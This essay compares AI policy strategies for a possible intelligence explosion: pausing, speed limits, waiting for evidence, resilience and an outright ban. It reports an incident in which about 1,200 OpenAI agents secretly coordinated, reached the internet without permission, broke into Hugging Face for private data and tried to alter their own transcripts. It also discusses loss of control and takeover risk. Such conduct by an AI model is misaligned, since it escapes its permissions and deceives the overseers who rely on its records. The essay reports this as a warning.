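Christiano wants AI companies to pause further progress on algorithms until they have secured their models and research secrets and are better prepared on alignment. He assumes a smooth but fast path, on which people can see the danger coming and have very little time. His argument goes roughly like this:

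1. Automated research could produce superintelligence within a year, and developers would probably lose control of their systems at some point in the process.
2. They will therefore need to slow down partway through.
3. If a rival can steal the model or the methods, slowing down partway only lets the rival take the lead.
4. Companies cannot yet prevent such a theft.
5. So they should pause before the process starts, while a pause can still work.

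The alignment problem is another reason to delay an intelligence explosion. In Patel's summary, Christiano thinks that better scoring programs and fixes for cheating will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. The main hope is that AI will solve the problem during the explosion. It would be unwise to start one relying on that hope if waiting could produce anything better.

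If a pause covered only algorithms, companies would go on buying chips. According to a comment on *AI pause will likely backfire*, an older essay, progress could then partly catch up after the pause, so that powerful AI arrives later but the most dangerous period is shorter. The stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the simple model of self-improvement on fixed hardware, having 3.3 times as many chips would shorten a first doubling from six months to less than two. A year's pause could therefore reduce the response time it was meant to provide, unless governments also limited chips or controlled the restart.

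Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a lasting speed limit to a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gives two reasons for changing his mind about slowing down. The first is that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that he was alarmed by an incident at OpenAI involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

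*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an incident involving about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had assigned to work on hacking tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to tamper with their own transcripts. The damage was small. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

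His September plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of continuing access as employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise stand in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that both sides comply.

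By late November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that people would lose its benefits.

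A speed limit would also shrink the safety margin that a warning threshold needs, because AI would improve less while people were responding.

When Senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate halt in September, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, "Pause to do what?" Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026) reports that Patel thought a halt could even increase the risk of a takeover. Amodei's essay gives a decent answer. He agrees that a pause made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on the models of the day was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study those behaviors. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

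In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, not one or two, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If so, Amodei's third step is essential, though he says little about it in his second essay. The most important disagreement among people who want to slow down is over how long the slowdown must last, and nobody can settle it without knowing how hard alignment is.

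Another question is who should control the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition pushes companies to take risks, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A common speed limit could help keep the leader in front. Altman and Elon Musk both welcomed Amodei's proposal, perhaps out of real concern or perhaps because the rule would suit large companies. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI leaders increasingly think they cannot safely slow down on their own and want governments, rivals or other institutions to impose restraint. Karpf's objection is therefore a good reason for a government to set the pace, but it does little to justify having no limit.

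Any regulator would need something to measure. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity changes smoothly and doesn't depend on a set of tasks that models soon master. But OpenAI's figures are for base models, which haven't yet had the training that teaches them to reason at length. A limit on perplexity alone would leave companies free to speed up that later training, which produced the last big change in the trend.

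### Waiting for clearer evidence

Ege Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. His view fits a smooth, slow path, which would leave time to act after the evidence improves. He considers an intelligence explosion within three years unlikely, and his median date for the full automation of work is 2040.

If an explosion in the next few years is unlikely, there is a case for waiting. An early pause would probably sacrifice medical and economic benefits for nothing, and a false alarm could make it harder to win support for a second pause when it mattered. Another year of data should also show whether Anthropic's acceleration continues. A line at the top of the discussion Patel published with Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo adds a political reason: "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." Without that public understanding, a pause might not last.

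The more likely an explosion is, the greater the risk of being caught by one during a year's wait. Someone in the middle of Erdil's range puts the chance of an explosion at 15 percent over three years, which is about 5 percent a year if the risk is the same each year. Someone at the bottom of Kokotajlo's range puts it at 50 percent, or about 21 percent a year. Even 5 percent a year is high for a risk this large, though an explosion would not necessarily end in disaster.

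Better evidence may not come in time, either. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. If Kokotajlo is right, people who wait for proof before preparing will get it only when superintelligence arrives. Irving (2026) raises this objection to waiting in the title of *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, and puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent.

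Cautious forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) recalls a 2022 tournament in which forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Anyone who waited for these forecasters to become worried before acting would have acted too late.

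Erdil could reply that waiting to pause is different from doing nothing. According to Patel, he and Kokotajlo agree that the world needs a workable plan even at Erdil's odds, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may later need a treaty. Waiting is much easier to defend if people decide now what evidence would change their minds and prepare their response. Otherwise, they can keep putting off the decision after every new result.

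### The September statement

On 28 September, 22 researchers and policy specialists published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a warning that tries to address this problem. Olson (2026) reported on the white paper in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*. The paper's first author is Alan Chan of the Centre for the Governance of AI. The other authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also signed the paper.

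The best-known sentence comes at the end: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." The authors list several things that could prevent an explosion. But they calculate that if AI did all the research, and the returns to research stayed at the level of some recent estimates, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. A year's worth of advances at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Ordinary policymaking could not keep up, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

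They ask policymakers to do three things. The first priority is to find out how far companies have automated their research, through mandatory reports and perhaps independent auditors inside the companies, much as nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants. The second is to develop ways to steer or restrain an intelligence explosion. They suggest conditions for continued development, limits on how much capability may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. They also want countries to prepare to verify agreements and to rehearse an explosion in war games. The third priority is to help society adapt, for instance with emergency plans and safeguards against governments that misuse AI.

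This is less than Christiano or Lifland wants, since it asks for the means to slow or pause AI development but doesn't ask anyone to use them yet. That is probably why senior people from competing companies could sign it. The proposal also warns that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. Still, nearly everything on its list would be useful both to people who want to pause now and to people who want to wait, and work on the items that take years to build has to start first.

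### Building resilience whatever the path

Some people think the debate about an intelligence explosion distracts from more useful work. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the most influential case for this view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that after a method is invented, people take decades to build products, adopt them and reorganise their work, so society has time to discover and correct harms.

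They also think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make matters worse by concentrating power and creating single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient, so that it can limit the damage from an attack or accident and recover quickly. That means better computer security, stronger institutions and public health systems that can cope with an outbreak, whether or not AI caused it.

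Noah Smith raises a related doubt in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* He complains that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to stop it, and he is increasingly sceptical that this is the right discussion to have. One good reason to agree with him is that an AI far below superintelligence could help somebody make a pathogen or bring down a power grid, whatever the value of r.

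The adoption delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are shortest where they matter most. A hospital that wants to use AI has to buy it, check it and retrain its staff. An AI company that automates its own research is both the inventor and the customer, and Anthropic handed a large share of its research over to AI within months. The Hugging Face incident didn't depend on anyone adopting a product either. So society could be right to expect AI to spread slowly through the economy and still face a very fast change in what the best systems can do.

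Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that ability alone doesn't give a system power, because it also needs money, machines and institutions, and people can withhold access to them. That answer is reasonable for AI that people can contain, but weaker for a system that can steal access, and resilience would help little if AI could already overpower everyone. Williams, who shares many of the sceptics' doubts, observes that their best arguments are about speed and scale. Those arguments suggest that self-improvement will be slower and superintelligence more uneven, but not that superintelligence won't arrive.

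The possibility of a fast path should also affect which defences governments build first. The September paper points out that attack and defence may both speed up in cybersecurity, because AI can find flaws and help fix them. But in biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, yet a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. Governments should therefore start with factories, stockpiles and anything else that AI can't speed up much.

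RAND, an American research organisation, has proposed a broader version of the same idea, which Clark (2026) describes in *Import AI 473*. The "Freedom of Action" strategy assumes that nobody knows what the next phase of takeoff will look like, so it calls for the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open. The country would invest in AI safety, learn to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, develop technology for verifying agreements, overhaul its security agencies and write emergency plans. Much of this would make a later slowdown possible, so resilience and restraint conflict less than their supporters sometimes suggest.

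### Stopping before any sign

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would not wait for a sign at all. Their argument covers a smooth path too, but it has a special force if a sudden jump is possible:

1. Nobody can exclude a jump, or say exactly how capable an AI has to be to overpower humanity.
2. The first AI above that level has to be safe, because people may get no second try.
3. Nobody knows how to make such an AI safe.
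4. A warning may therefore come too late or not at all, so the world has to stop while AI is still too weak to win.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for an international ban. It suggests making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and also making it illegal to publish research on more powerful AI methods. The research ban follows from the book's view that AI may be only one idea away from a sudden jump. Limiting chips would then not be enough, because the new idea might work on a small number of them.

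David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal, took a similar position two days after Amodei's first essay. He warned that slowing down would not be enough and that humanity could lose control unless developers stopped building more powerful systems, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka uzmanından "yavaşlamanın" yetmeyeceği, ileri sistemlerin inşasının "durdurulması" gerektiği uyarısı*.

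A ban would do a lot of harm if the danger were distant. A long delay to AI would probably lead to more deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. It is also unclear when a ban should end. If no sign can show that a jump is near, it is hard to see what sign could show that one is far away. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the ban should last until people understand alignment well enough to get it right the first time, but nobody knows whether that would take ten years or a hundred.

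A partial pause might be worse than none. *We're not ready*, whose author thinks the world is unprepared for dangerous models, raises the concern that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or governments might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving. There is little sign that appeals alone will achieve even a partial pause. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that an earlier open letter calling for a pause had no effect on the industry's pace.

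Lifland proposes a version that allows for negotiations failing. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they had to to stay ahead. This plan lacks the certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but it is much easier to start. How well it works depends on whether China would see a pause as an invitation to talk or a chance to catch up.

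Past technologies suggest roughly a one-in-ten chance of a sudden jump in AI capability. For someone who expects a jump to kill everyone, that is more than enough to justify stopping AI development. Someone who thinks people could survive a jump, or who trusts a ban less than a limit on the pace of development, can accept the same estimate and choose a different policy.

### Five strategies on three paths

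Mowshowitz wrote in November that he had seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if somebody built it in 2027. Each strategy does best on the path its supporters expect, and some fail badly on the others:

| Strategy | Smooth and slow | Smooth and fast | Sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release step by step | Gains years of practice with real systems. Loses little. | Gains some early lessons. Loses time, because hurrying brought takeoff forward. | Gains few relevant lessons. Loses preparation time. |
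| Slow down before the loop closes | Gains extra safety research. Loses some benefits of AI, and perhaps the lead over rivals. | Gains time when models are most worth studying. Loses much of it if rivals carry on or chips pile up. | Gains security and perhaps a delay. Loses if the jump comes from work that the limits do not cover. |
| Wait for clearer evidence | Gains better decisions and avoids a false alarm. Loses little. | Gains a little evidence. Loses much of the response time. | Gains nothing, as no warning comes. Loses the chance to act. |
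| Build resilience | Gains defences that are ready in time. Loses only their cost. | Gains the quick defences. Loses the slow ones, which come too late. | Gains whatever is already in place. Loses if AI can overpower people. |
| Stop before any sign | Gains time for alignment. Loses many years of AI's benefits. | Gains the most time if the ban holds. Loses if it leaks or ends with a large overhang. | Gains the best chance of preventing the jump. Loses if secret research continues. |
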